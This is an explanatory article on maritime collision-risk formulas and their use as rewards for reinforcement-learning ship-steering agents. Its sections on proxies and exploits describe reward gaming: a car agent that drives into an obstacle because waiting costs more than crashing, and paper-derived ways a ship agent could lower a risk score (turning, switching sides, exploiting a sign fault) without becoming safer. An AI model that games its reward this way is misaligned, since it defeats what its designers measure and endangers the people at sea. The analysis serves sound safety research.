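# Engineered risk metrics as training targets and how agents exploit them

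## Collision risk at sea and learning from a reward

A collision risk metric is a formula that expresses the danger of an encounter between two ships as a number. Ship radars already compute simple ones. *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires a radar to raise an alarm when both the distance between the ships at their closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until that point (TCPA) fall below preset limits. Both values are forecasts that assume the ships hold course and speed. Researchers have since put formulas of this kind into the score that a computer program, the agent, learns to maximise while it practises steering a simulated ship.

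An officer who hears a collision alarm looks out of the window and decides how seriously to take it. A training procedure reinforces whatever steering scored well, without any similar check. Whether that steering is also safe depends on how well the formula tracks danger, including in situations its designer never imagined.

### Four encounters and their rules

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, or COLREGs, determine whether each ship must give way when two meet. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* contains their text. For two power-driven ships in sight of one another, the rules distinguish four types of encounter. The own ship is the one the agent steers, and a target ship is any other ship it meets.

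| Encounter | Geometry | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on (Rule 14) | The target ship is ahead or nearly ahead, on an opposite or nearly opposite course | Both ships: each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side (left to left) |
| Crossing from starboard (Rule 15) | The target ship comes from the own ship's right | The own ship, which should avoid crossing ahead of the target ship |
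| Crossing from port (Rules 15 and 17) | The target ship comes from the own ship's left | The target ship; the own ship keeps its course and speed |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship, until it is finally past and clear |

When the own ship has a duty to keep its course and speed, Rule 17 still allows it to manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the target ship is not taking proper action. It must manoeuvre once the two are so close that the target ship alone can no longer prevent a collision. The correct behaviour can therefore change during an encounter, depending on a judgement about the target ship's conduct.

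Rule 16 requires a ship that must give way to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily, by eye or on radar. A series of small changes should be avoided, and the ships must pass at a safe distance. None of these requirements is defined by a number. In the rules on collision risk, avoiding action and the four encounters, the only measurement is the 22.5° that defines overtaking. Much of the rest applies only "if the circumstances of the case admit".

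Mariners can act on terms like "substantial" and "early", and courts can debate their meaning afterwards, but a reward function has to return a number at every step. Someone must first decide whether a fifteen-degree turn is substantial and whether four minutes ahead is early, and the right answers depend on the size of the ships and the room around them. Sorting encounters into the four types requires a similar choice, since Rule 14 gives no angle for "nearly ahead".

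In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) found Rule 8 and the rule on safe speed particularly hard to quantify, and limited their steering agent to Rules 14 to 16. A 2026 survey, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, lists translating the COLREGs into algorithms among the continuing challenges.

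Larsen and colleagues also point out that a formula measuring only danger does not reward a ship for making its intentions clear, and better thresholds would not fix this. The COLREGs call for sharp turns because the other crew can read them, even though a sharp turn is often not the best manoeuvre for saving fuel or even for reducing the risk of collision.

### Where positions and speeds come from

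Any risk formula needs the target ship's position and velocity. Radar measures distance and bearing from the ship's echo, and a tracking program calculates velocity by following that echo over successive sweeps. The IMO standard allows a distance error of 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of one degree, which is nearly 200 metres sideways at six nautical miles. The tracker must show the trend of a target's motion within one minute and its predicted motion within three. Accuracy may drop significantly during or shortly after a manoeuvre by either ship, including one made to avoid a collision.

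The second source is the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, it is required on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on other voyages, and all passenger ships. Many small craft don't have to carry it, so an agent relying only on AIS could miss them.

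Researchers also build simulators from recorded AIS messages. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) released about 141 million messages from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. The messages are about three minutes apart, and the simulator draws straight lines between them to get a position every ten seconds. If a ship swerved and returned to its course between two messages, the simulation would show it sailing straight.

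### Learning to steer from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, for example, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer a simulated two-metre craft across a square of water 32 metres wide, among three to six target ships moving in straight lines.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment: the own ship's position, heading, velocity and rate of turn, and the position and velocity of every target ship. Zhang and colleagues withhold the exact state from the agent. The agent gets noisy measurements of the target ships, smoothed by a statistical filter, and acts on the resulting estimate. Ten times a second it chooses an *action*, which is two numbers, a forward thrust and a turning force. The *policy* is the rule that turns the estimated state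 into an action. Here, as in most current work, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*, a number that sums several terms. The craft gains 30 points for each metre it moves closer to its goal and loses a hundredth of a point for each step. It also loses a small amount for straying from the direct line and for turning fast. Arrival adds 200 points, a collision subtracts 300, and running out of time subtracts 50.

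The agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, which is ten seconds for this craft, counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. A collision ten seconds ahead therefore counts for about 110 points in the current decision, compared with 300 for an immediate one.

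Zhang and colleagues and Larsen and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm. The agent runs its current policy for a while, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the estimate and less probable if they turned out worse. This cycle repeats with the slightly changed policy, and safety affects it only through the numbers in the reward.

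Rewarding an agent only for arriving and penalizing it only for colliding gives it little information about which decision caused a collision. Pham and colleagues note that a ship's passage lasts from tens of minutes to over an hour, and that large ships cannot stop or turn quickly. With one decision every ten seconds, an hour contains 360 decisions, and the one that made the collision unavoidable may come many minutes before the impact. The agent needs many episodes to single out that decision. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes the same difficulty with the traffic rules. Rewarding compliance only at the final step made the rules significantly harder to learn, so the designers had the program check compliance repeatedly during each episode.

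Near misses are the other weakness. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, which covers self-driving cars, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) observe that a plain collision penalty scores a trajectory that almost ends in a crash the same as a comfortable one. A ship-steering agent trained this way can repeatedly pass a metre from another hull without being penalised.

A bare penalty can still be workable. *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) describes an agent that receives no reward until the episode ends, then +1 for success or −1 for a collision. Its designers wanted the reward to be as simple as possible. They used TCPA only to sort the obstacles in the agent's state, so this forecast was not part of the reward.

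Most of the ship agents described here instead get a continuous measure of danger on top of the collision penalty, as Abouelazm and colleagues recommend for cars. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) uses a number from 0 (no risk) to 1 (a collision) and calls its construction centrally important because it directly signals how critical another ship is. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) bases the safety part of the reward on DCPA and TCPA.

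The risk term of Zhang and colleagues does the same. It penalises the craft for every target ship forecast to pass within four metres during the next twelve seconds, and the penalty is larger for closer and sooner passes. For a pass at one metre in six seconds, the penalty is about 1.3 points per step, or 13 points per second. If the craft turns and the forecast distance rises to three metres, the penalty drops to about a ninth of its previous value within a tenth of a second. A continuous risk measure is attractive because the agent gets feedback soon after the action responsible for it.

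The same property gives the risk index a large influence on what the agent learns. In the training run of Larsen and colleagues, the collision rate fell to near zero after roughly 4,000 episodes. From then on, the agent rarely received the collision penalty and could learn little from it, so almost everything it still learned about other ships came from the risk index.

### Proxies, exploits and the evidence for them

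A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of what the designer wants. Larsen and colleagues, who also use the term, reason that because the COLREGs exist to reduce collision risk, an agent that learns to keep a risk index low may also learn to follow the rules. Their tests support this reasoning for simple cases, as the agent behaved correctly in all 100 trials of each of three two-ship encounters. They add that the same behaviour is not guaranteed in more complex traffic.

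An *exploit* is behaviour that improves the proxy without improving, or while harming, what the proxy stands for. Abouelazm and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Knox and others, in which a car is stuck behind an obstacle that blocks the road and receives a penalty for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, those penalties add up to more than the penalty for a crash, so driving into the obstacle gives a higher total reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

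The evidence that a ship agent can exploit its risk formula varies widely in strength, so it helps to check what kind of evidence supports each claim.

Some of the evidence is *derived on paper*. The index of Larsen and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, includes a term for the target ship's bearing that adds 0.2 when the ship is dead ahead and nothing when it is directly off the port side. A turn that moves the target ship from the first position to the second therefore lowers the index by 0.2, even if the ships are no farther apart. This calculation shows that an agent could exploit the term, but not whether any agent has done so.

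Other evidence is indirect and comes from a repair to the formula. After building their index from DCPA, TCPA, distance and bearing, Larsen and colleagues found that they had to add a term to deter the own ship from crossing ahead of target ships. The earlier index therefore probably penalized the agent too little for crossing ahead, though they do not report how often it did so.

The strongest evidence is *observed in a trained agent*, but an observed failure counts as an exploit only if the dangerous behaviour also earned the agent a better score. Pham and colleagues ran learned policies through recorded traffic and found that they can reach most destinations and yet collide in 20 to 45% of episodes. These collisions are observed failures, but not necessarily exploits. Some of the policies had learned by imitating recorded ships, with no reward to exploit, and a policy trained on reward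 may collide merely because it steers badly.

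## Risk measured by the closest point of approach

Before radars contained computers, officers plotted a target ship's movement by hand to find the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until it (TCPA) (Lenart, 2015, *Analysis of Collision Threat Parameters and Criteria*). Radars now calculate both, and many formulas for collision risk start from them. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues) treats DCPA as the severity of a possible collision and TCPA as its urgency.

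*A Survey on Ship Collision Risk Evaluation* (Xu and Wang, 2014) traces the field back to traffic statistics, such as the number of collisions or near misses in a stretch of water. These statistics can show that a strait is dangerous, but they don't help an officer decide whether to turn for a particular ship.

### Deriving the two quantities

Let r be the position of the target ship relative to the own ship, and v its relative velocity. If both ships hold course and speed, the relative position after t seconds is r + vt, and the squared distance between them is

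d²(t) = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

The dot product r·v multiplies the two eastward components, multiplies the two northward components, and adds the results. It is negative while the ships are getting closer. The distance is smallest when the derivative, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero, which gives

TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

For example, two ships are 6,000 m apart and approaching head-on, each moving at 7 m/s. If the own ship is heading north, r is (0, 6,000) and v is (0, −14). Then r·v is −84,000 and |v|² is 196, so TCPA is 429 seconds and DCPA is 0. If the target ship's track lay 500 m further east, TCPA would be the same and DCPA would be 500 m.

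Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach Metrics*, rewrite the squared distance as

d²(t) = |v|²(t − TCPA)² + DCPA²

They prove that, with constant velocities and perfect measurements, two circular craft that are not yet touching will collide if and only if TCPA is positive and DCPA is no larger than the sum of their radii. The geometry is therefore sound, and the weaknesses of the two measures come from their assumptions and omissions.

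### Ships that turn

The largest assumption is that neither ship will change course or speed. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a warning system that flagged two ships because they would pass 226 m apart in 101.6 minutes if they held course and speed. At 7 m/s, a ship covers nearly 43 km in that time. A course change of one degree at the start would put it about 745 m to one side, more than three times the forecast passing distance. The warning may still be useful as early notice, but the 226 m figure is a poor guide to how close the ships will pass.

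Training in simulation can hide this weakness. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin assume, as Zhang and colleagues do, that target ships move in straight lines. The target ships therefore never deviate from the forecast, and the agent gets no practice with ships that turn after a safe pass was forecast.

Turns already in progress cause a related error, because the formulas use each ship's present velocity and ignore its rate of turn. Suppose the own ship in the head-on case starts turning to starboard at a distance of 6,000 m. DCPA is about 260 m once the heading has changed by 5°, 520 m at 10° and 1,040 m at 20°, although the ship has barely moved sideways. Each value is correct only if the ship stops turning at that moment. If it turns back, DCPA returns to nearly zero. The error is more dangerous when a target ship is turning towards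 the own ship, because DCPA can stay above a safe distance until the target has completed most of its turn.

### Nearly parallel courses

Two ships sail side by side, 400 m apart, on the same course at 7 m/s. Their relative velocity is zero, so the formula for TCPA divides by zero. For this case, Lenart and Dietrich et al. both set TCPA to 0 and DCPA to the present distance by convention.

Now the target ship, 400 m to the east, turns 5° towards the own ship. The relative position is (400, 0) and the relative velocity is about (−0.610, −0.027). That makes r·v about −244 and |v|² about 0.373, so TCPA is about 654 seconds and DCPA about 17 m. For two large ships, 17 m between their centres means a collision. The turn has reduced DCPA from 400 m to 17 m, and other small turns have equally abrupt effects.

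| Turn towards the other ship | DCPA | TCPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 m by convention | Undefined; 0 by convention |
| 1° | 3.5 m | 55 minutes |
| 5° | 17 m | 11 minutes |
| 15° | 52 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 30° | 104 m | 1.8 minutes |

The gentlest turn, of one degree, has the smallest DCPA, so it ranks as the most dangerous by DCPA alone, even though it leaves almost an hour to correct the course.

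If the TCPA limit of a radar alarm is ten minutes, the 5° turn sets off the alarm 54 seconds later, when the ships are 367 m apart, a little more than the length of the 320 m tanker that Waltz and Okhrin simulate.

Lenart gives an example at longer range. An officer has set the alarm to sound when DCPA is below 3 nautical miles and TCPA is below 10 minutes. A target ship 2.7 nautical miles away, with a relative speed of 8.4 knots, will pass 1.8 nautical miles off in 14.4 minutes. It has been within 3 nautical miles for nearly three minutes, but the rule classifies it as safe because its TCPA is above 10 minutes.

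One remedy is to count any ship closer than the safe distance as a threat, whatever its TCPA. Lenart's other remedy replaces TCPA with the time until the target ship first comes within the safe distance D:

time to safe distance = TCPA − √(D² − DCPA²)/|v|

If the result is negative and the ship is still inside D, Lenart sets the result to zero. The amount subtracted grows as the relative speed falls, so the ordinary alarm is most likely to miss ships that approach slowly.

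Waltz and Okhrin added a current-distance term to their risk index for the same reason. The change is indirect evidence of a fault, and they justify it with geometry rather than with the behaviour of a trained agent.

### The distance test in aviation

Aviation engineers had already encountered the problem of slow approaches. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and can recommend a climb or descent. Katz et al. (2025) list it and its successor, ACAS X, among the systems that regulators have accepted.

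According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on TCAS, the system relies mainly on *tau*, the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. Tau approximates TCPA. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS can recommend a manoeuvre when tau falls below 25 seconds, if the aircraft also meet a similar test on altitude.

At high closing speeds, this gives plenty of room. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots reach a tau of 25 seconds when they are 6.25 nautical miles apart. If one slowly overtakes the other at a closing speed of 20 knots, tau does not fall to 25 seconds until they are 0.14 nautical miles apart, or about 260 m. TCAS therefore uses a modified version, whose formula appears in Kuchar (2006), *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*:

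modified tau = (s² − D²)/(s × closing speed)

Here s is the present distance and D is a fixed distance, 0.55 nautical miles at these altitudes. Inside D, modified tau is zero. The slow approach, where plain tau fails, now meets the 25-second limit at 0.62 nautical miles instead of 0.14. The fast approach barely changes, meeting the limit at 6.30 nautical miles instead of 6.25.

When aircraft are already close and converging slowly on nearly parallel tracks, modified tau can be more than 20 seconds shorter than the actual time to collision. TCAS may then recommend a descent when a climb would be safer, and both aircraft can end up descending together. Kuchar simulated 200,000 encounters at each of five altitude levels for every combination of formula, equipment and pilot response. A more exact formula resolved many of the slow approaches, but overall it slightly raised the risk in encounters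 with aircraft that lacked TCAS. Kuchar concluded that the results did not support changing the formula, and noted that nobody had identified a failure of this kind in actual flights.

### After the ships have passed

Once two ships have passed each other, TCPA is negative, but the DCPA formula still returns the distance at which they passed. In the parallel case, DCPA is 17 m whether the target ship turns 5° towards the own ship or 5° away from it, while TCPA is +654 seconds for the turn towards it and −654 seconds for the turn away. A program that checked only DCPA would treat the two turns as equally dangerous.

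Dietrich and colleagues measured this effect by sampling 10,000 possible positions and velocities for two craft on parallel courses. With DCPA alone, 43% of the samples counted as collisions. Also requiring a positive TCPA reduced the share to 21%.

Designers treat negative TCPA values in different ways. Lenart replaces DCPA with the present distance and TCPA with zero, so the alarm continues until the target ship is outside the safe distance. *AI on the Water* (2023), which applies reinforcement learning to ship navigation, defines risk as exp(−DCPA − TCPA) while TCPA is positive, and as zero otherwise. With a DCPA of 0.1, the risk rises to about 0.90 as the ships reach their closest point. It then drops immediately to zero, although the ships are still almost as close and a turn could bring them together.

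The same formula assigns zero risk to two ships sailing exactly side by side, at any distance. Both results are derived mathematically. Waltz and Okhrin avoid the sudden drop by multiplying TCPA by 1.5 before the closest point and by 20 afterwards, so the risk falls quickly but continuously.

### Measurement error

Errors in position and velocity matter most when the relative velocity is small. If the measured course of one of the parallel ships varies by a degree to either side, TCPA switches between plus and minus 55 minutes. DCPA falls to 3.5 m in both cases, even though neither ship has turned and they remain 400 m apart.

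Dietrich and colleagues show that an obvious remedy, calculating separate ranges for DCPA and TCPA, loses the connection between the two. Suppose the sensors show only that the target ship has turned between 1° and 5° towards the own ship. According to the table, DCPA is then between 3.5 and 17 m, and TCPA is between 11 and 55 minutes. Combining the worst value of each gives a 3.5 m pass in 11 minutes, which no turn in that range would produce.

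Ignoring the errors can be worse. In one simulated crossing, none of the own craft's possible velocities led to a collision when the other estimates were treated as exact. But when Dietrich and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from within the error bounds of all the positions and velocities, 19% of the samples led to a collision.

### Passing ahead, and room to manoeuvre

DCPA does not distinguish between passing ahead of a ship and passing behind it. Suppose the own ship is heading north and a target ship is crossing from starboard on a westerly course, both at 7 m/s. If the target ship starts 3,000 m east and 3,300 m north of the own ship, the own ship passes 300 m behind it. If it starts 3,000 m east and 2,700 m north, the own ship crosses 300 m ahead of it, which the own ship should avoid under Rule 15. DCPA is 212 m in both cases.

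Some navigators therefore also use the bow crossing range, the distance at which one ship crosses ahead of another. The value is negative if the ship crosses astern. The measure first appeared in radar systems in the early 1980s, according to *Simulation Environment in Python for Ship Encounter Situations* (Stolzmann and Szłapczyńska, 2023).

DCPA and TCPA do not account for how well a ship can manoeuvre. *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships* (Huang and van Gelder, 2020) simulated an 88-metre ship travelling at 10 knots and calculated the share of its available course and speed changes that would still let a target ship enter its safety zone. DCPA was zero and TCPA was nine minutes in every case. The share was 48% with the ship's normal steering and engine forces, 37% with forces 30% stronger, and 66% with forces 30% weaker. For an imaginary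 ship able to change course and speed instantly, it was 16%.

In another set of simulations, they kept DCPA, TCPA and the current distance fixed and moved the target ship around the own ship. Escape was hardest when the target ship was directly to one side. They also point out that a third ship can block an escape route without being on a collision course, so calculating risk for one pair of ships at a time can miss the danger.

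### Human judgement and automatic use

*An analysis of domain-based ship collision risk parameters* (2016) reports that many researchers consider the two measures insufficient for estimating collision risk or planning manoeuvres. Newer measures often use a ship domain, an area around a ship that other ships should not enter. Baldauf, Benedict and colleagues studied alarms on board ships and compared them with TCAS. They found the situation at sea unsatisfactory, with alarms that relied on fixed limits and used little of the available information. Huang and van Gelder add that these alarms are so frequent in dense traffic that officers usually switch them off, and that in other situations an alarm may come only after a collision has become unavoidable.

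An early formula by Kearon combined DCPA and TCPA by weighting them, squaring them and adding the squares. Xu and Wang consider its results poor, partly because DCPA is a distance and TCPA is a time. The weights have to make the two comparable, and geometry alone does not determine the weights.

The measures are easier to defend as aids for an officer on watch. They are simple to calculate. Huang and van Gelder acknowledge that they work well for identifying which ships might collide and for giving early warning, but object to using them to decide when a ship must take evasive action. An officer can see that a ship 400 m away on a parallel course is dangerously close, whatever its TCPA. The officer can also notice another ship starting to turn, and knows roughly how long their own ship takes to respond.

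Automatic systems use the measures without that check. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) calculates which velocities to avoid only for ships whose DCPA and TCPA are below set limits. If those limits wrongly exclude a ship, it does not affect the collision-avoidance calculation. When DCPA and TCPA are part of a reward, they also help determine which manoeuvre scores best at every step, which is close to the use that Huang and van Gelder reject.

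## Risk measured by ship domains and by remaining manoeuvres

A limit on DCPA works like a circle around own ship, so 500 m ahead counts the same as 500 m astern. A ship domain replaces the circle with an area that can reach further in some directions than others. Fujii and Tanaka introduced the idea in 1971. Their domain was an ellipse centred on the ship, with axes measured in ship lengths, as Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska (2021) recount in *A ship domain-based model of collision risk for near-miss detection*. Goodwin then divided the area into three sectors, each with its own radius. Davis used a circle and Coldwell an ellipse, and both moved the ship off the centre.

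Many ship domains reach further ahead and to starboard than astern and to port because their shapes reflect the COLREGs rules for crossing and head-on encounters.

Researchers draw the boundary of a ship domain from recorded traffic, navigators' judgement or theoretical analysis. One study of North Sea traffic placed it so that only 0.5% of passing vessels came inside. A vessel that enters such a domain is passing unusually close, but not necessarily nearly colliding. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska define the domain as the area a navigator would like to keep clear, and acknowledge that this includes a subjective sense of comfort. They therefore tolerate minor violations and call an encounter a near miss only if something else adds to the danger, such as a high relative speed, nearly perpendicular courses, a late manoeuvre or a third ship close by.

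Ship domains have no standard size either. *A Novel Ship Domain-oriented Parameter of Ship Collision Risk* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2023) uses an ellipse with semi-axes of ten and five ship lengths, or 3,200 m and 1,600 m for a 320 m tanker. Other domains are much smaller. *Review of ship safety domains* (2017) notes that definitions, safety criteria and results differ between authors, sometimes greatly.

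### Whose domain counts

Suppose a 320 m tanker has a domain that extends 960 m ahead and to starboard, but 320 m astern and to port, with a quarter-ellipse joining each pair of neighbouring points. A second tanker with the same domain sails beside it on a parallel course, 400 m away. Whether this counts as a violation depends on which of four criteria the designer chose.

| Criterion for a violation | Target ship 400 m to starboard | Target ship 400 m to port |
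|---|---|---|
| The target ship is inside the own ship's domain | Yes | No |
| The own ship is inside the target ship's domain | No | Yes |
| Either ship is inside the other's domain | Yes | Yes |
| The two domains overlap | Yes | Yes |

Under the first criterion, the two crews would get opposite answers about the same encounter. The ship on the left has a violation to starboard, while the ship on the right has a clear port side. In a reward based on that criterion, an agent could remove the penalty by moving from one side of its neighbour to the other, with the distance unchanged. (This follows from the geometry on paper, and no trained agent is involved.)

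The third and fourth criteria give the same result for both ships, but the overlap criterion is much stricter. These two domains overlap until the ships are 1,280 m apart, which is the starboard reach of one plus the port reach of the other. Ships of different sizes can also get conflicting results, because domains usually grow with ship length. Yang and colleagues deal with this by calculating their measure for each ship and using the higher value for both.

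An asymmetric domain can encourage the starboard turn that the rules require in a head-on encounter. In *A Simulative Comparison of Ship Domains and Their Polygonal Approximations*, Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska simulated ships on collision courses and calculated the smallest turn that kept the own ship out of the target ship's domain. With Coldwell's domain in a head-on encounter, the own ship had to turn 21.90° to port but only 10.85° to starboard, because a starboard turn takes it past the target ship's port side, where the domain is narrow. With Fujii's symmetric ellipse, the turn was 20.05° in either direction.

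The smallest turn that clears a domain may still be too small to satisfy Rule 8. The domain's exact outline also matters. In the same simulations, replacing the original curve with an eight-cornered polygon changed the required turn by up to four degrees, an error the two researchers consider unacceptable.

### Degree and time of violation

A violation is a yes-or-no result. A ship that clips the edge of the domain counts the same as one on course for the bridge, so an agent inside the boundary gets no credit for moving most of the way out. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska grade the violation by asking how far the domain would have to shrink for the other ship to pass exactly on its edge. If the target ship is x metres to the side and y metres ahead or astern, and the domain reaches a metres and b metres in those directions, the scale factor f at any moment is given by

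f² = (x/a)² + (y/b)²

The smallest value of f, assuming that both ships hold course and speed, is the approach factor f_min. The degree of domain violation is then

DDV = max(1 − f_min, 0)

For the tanker with a neighbour 400 m to starboard, f_min is 400/960, or 0.42, so the degree of violation is 0.58. If the neighbour moves out to 500 m, the degree falls to 0.48. With the neighbour 400 m to port, f_min is 400/320, or 1.25, and the degree is zero. It stays at zero for every greater distance, so passing just outside the domain scores the same as passing five kilometres away.

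The time to domain violation (TDV) is the time until the target ship enters the domain, and the time to domain exit (TDE) is the time until it leaves. They are the two solutions of f = 1. In the head-on encounter of the previous section, the ships are 6,000 m apart and closing at 14 m/s. The target ship enters the tanker's domain after 360 seconds, when it is 960 m ahead. It would leave after 451 seconds, 320 m astern, if the collision did not stop it.

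Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska surround the domain with a larger area, the arena, in which a target ship needs monitoring. For analysing recorded encounters, they suggest using an enlarged copy of the domain, and in their example they enlarge it by a factor of three. In the head-on case, the target ship would enter such an arena after 223 seconds. Any change of course or speed inside the arena counts as a late manoeuvre and raises the risk. They add that a ship that has failed to act early must still manoeuvre, which matters if the same term is used as a penalty in a reward.

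The degree of violation does not account for speed or urgency. It equals 1 for any ship on an exact collision course, whether the collision is one minute away or twenty. The full model therefore adds relative speed, the angle between the courses, late manoeuvres and nearby traffic. The rules for combining these factors come from interviews with three navigators, two active and one retired, and from the developers' own views.

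The degree of violation and the times both assume constant course and speed, so they share the weaknesses of DCPA and TCPA. If the neighbour 400 m to port turns 5° towards the tanker, the degree of violation jumps from 0 to 0.95, although the ships have hardly moved relative to each other.

### Measuring the overlap

Yang and colleagues measure the current overlap of the two ships' domains as a share of one domain's area. To show what DCPA misses, they constructed 14 encounters that all had a DCPA of 0.1 nautical miles (185 m) but had overlaps ranging from 1.78% to 86.30%.

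Part of that range comes from the side on which the ships pass. In two head-on encounters, the target ship was 0.3 nautical miles ahead and would pass at the same distance in both, so DCPA alone cannot distinguish them. The overlap was 50.70% if the target ship was going to pass to port and 86.30% if to starboard, the side the COLREGs discourage.

Much of the remaining difference in overlap comes from the present distance between the ships, which TCPA would partly capture. The ship with the lowest overlap is 1.5 nautical miles ahead and three minutes from the closest point of approach, while the ship with the highest overlap is 76 seconds from it. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of using DCPA alone, but a weaker criticism of using DCPA and TCPA together.

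In a fifteenth encounter from the same data, the target ship is also 1.5 nautical miles ahead and is on an exact collision course. The overlap is 4.39%, but it would be 6.30% if the ship were going to pass 185 m to starboard. Measured by overlap, a ship that will pass clear is therefore more dangerous than one that will collide. At that range only the edges of the domains touch, and their shape affects the overlap more than the courses do.

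Yang and colleagues recognise that a snapshot can mislead, and they add a correction for change over time:

CSD = overlap + k × (change in overlap since the previous step)

CSD stands for "current state of domain". In crossing encounters, k is −10 when the overlap is growing and +10 when it is shrinking. For overtaking the values are −5 and +5, and for head-on encounters k is zero. With these signs, the correction never raises the score. A crossing ship whose overlap has just grown from 39% to 40% gets a score of 0.40 − 10 × 0.01, or 0.30, while one whose overlap has stayed at 40% gets 0.40. An agent rewarded for a low score would do better while the overlap was growing than while it was constant. This fault, too, is derived on paper from the published formula.

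### Counting the manoeuvres that remain

Domains and closest-approach measures both describe where the ships are going. Huang and van Gelder (2019), in *Time-Varying Risk Measurement for Ship Collision Prevention*, also take account of what the own ship can still do, using an early version of the measure described in the previous section:

risk = reachable velocities that lead to a collision / all reachable velocities

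A velocity here is a combination of course and speed. If a ship has four equally likely velocities and two of them avoid the collision, the risk is 0.5. When only one still avoids it, the risk is 0.75.

The calculation begins with the *velocity obstacle*, the set of all own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision if the ship held them. For circular ships, the proof by Dietrich and colleagues implies that these are exactly the velocities for which DCPA and TCPA predict a collision. Huang and van Gelder therefore apply the DCPA and TCPA test to every velocity the ship could adopt, not only its present one.

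The program next determines which velocities the ship can reach before the collision would occur. It lays a grid over all courses and speeds and calculates the shortest time needed to reach each point, comparing changing speed before turning, turning before changing speed, and doing both at once. The risk rises as the ships approach each other because more velocities lead to a collision and fewer remain reachable.

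The 2019 simulations use a large tanker travelling at 10 knots. In one of them, a 150 m ship approaches on a collision course from port at 18 knots. By 67 seconds before impact, every velocity the tanker can reach leads to a collision, so the risk is 1. TCPA would show the 67 seconds remaining, but not that the tanker could no longer avoid a collision.

The measure also rises when ships narrowly avoid a collision. In five crossings with the same TCPA, the target ship passed at distances from 0 to 0.9 nautical miles, and the risk was lower for wider passes. At 0.15 nautical miles, only 28 m more than the sum of the two radii, the risk peaked above 0.5 and then fell as the ship went by.

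One calculation can cover several target ships, because the program combines the velocities they block. In their 2020 paper, Huang and van Gelder compare this approach with three ways of merging separate risk values for each pair of ships. Taking the maximum ignores the less dangerous ships. Adding the values can make many harmless ships look like one serious threat. Averaging is the worst of the three for a reward, because another harmless ship lowers the combined risk. With their own measure, an extra ship never reduces the risk, and it adds nothing if the manoeuvres it blocks were already blocked.

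Designers can include the COLREGs by removing forbidden manoeuvres from the count. In a crossing from starboard, the 2019 study removed all turns to port, most of which would have avoided the collision. The risk rose slightly, so a ship obeying the rule has to act earlier to keep the same margin.

### What the manoeuvre count assumes

Huang and van Gelder call their result a probability, but it is better understood as a measure of how much room for error remains. It is a probability only if the ship's manoeuvre is chosen at random. Huang and van Gelder assume that all reachable velocities are equally likely because they had no data on which ones officers prefer. When the risk is 0.5, a competent officer chooses from the half of those velocities that are safe.

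The 2019 version also assumes that target ships hold a known course and speed, that every ship is a circle with a diameter equal to the ship's length, that ships lose no speed when they turn, and that there is no wind or current. *Towards real-time ship collision risk analysis* (Li, Mou and colleagues, 2022) extends the measure to target ships whose motion is uncertain.

The 2019 version also simplifies the own ship's motion, calculating the velocity obstacle as if the encounter stood still while the ship turned. This is acceptable at long range but not at short range. The 2020 version models the turn and the automatic controller that carries it out, so the result depends on the controller. Huang and van Gelder point out that a risk of 1 means that the ship cannot escape with its present controller, and that a human officer might still avoid the collision by changing the settings.

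*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* uses the measure to set the danger of each training situation, not as a reward for the agent. The paper reports that more difficult training greatly improved the agent's performance. Each assessment checks 121 trajectories, one for each combination of 11 levels of thrust and 11 levels of turning force. With six target ships, this requires up to 726 checks, compared with six calculations of DCPA.

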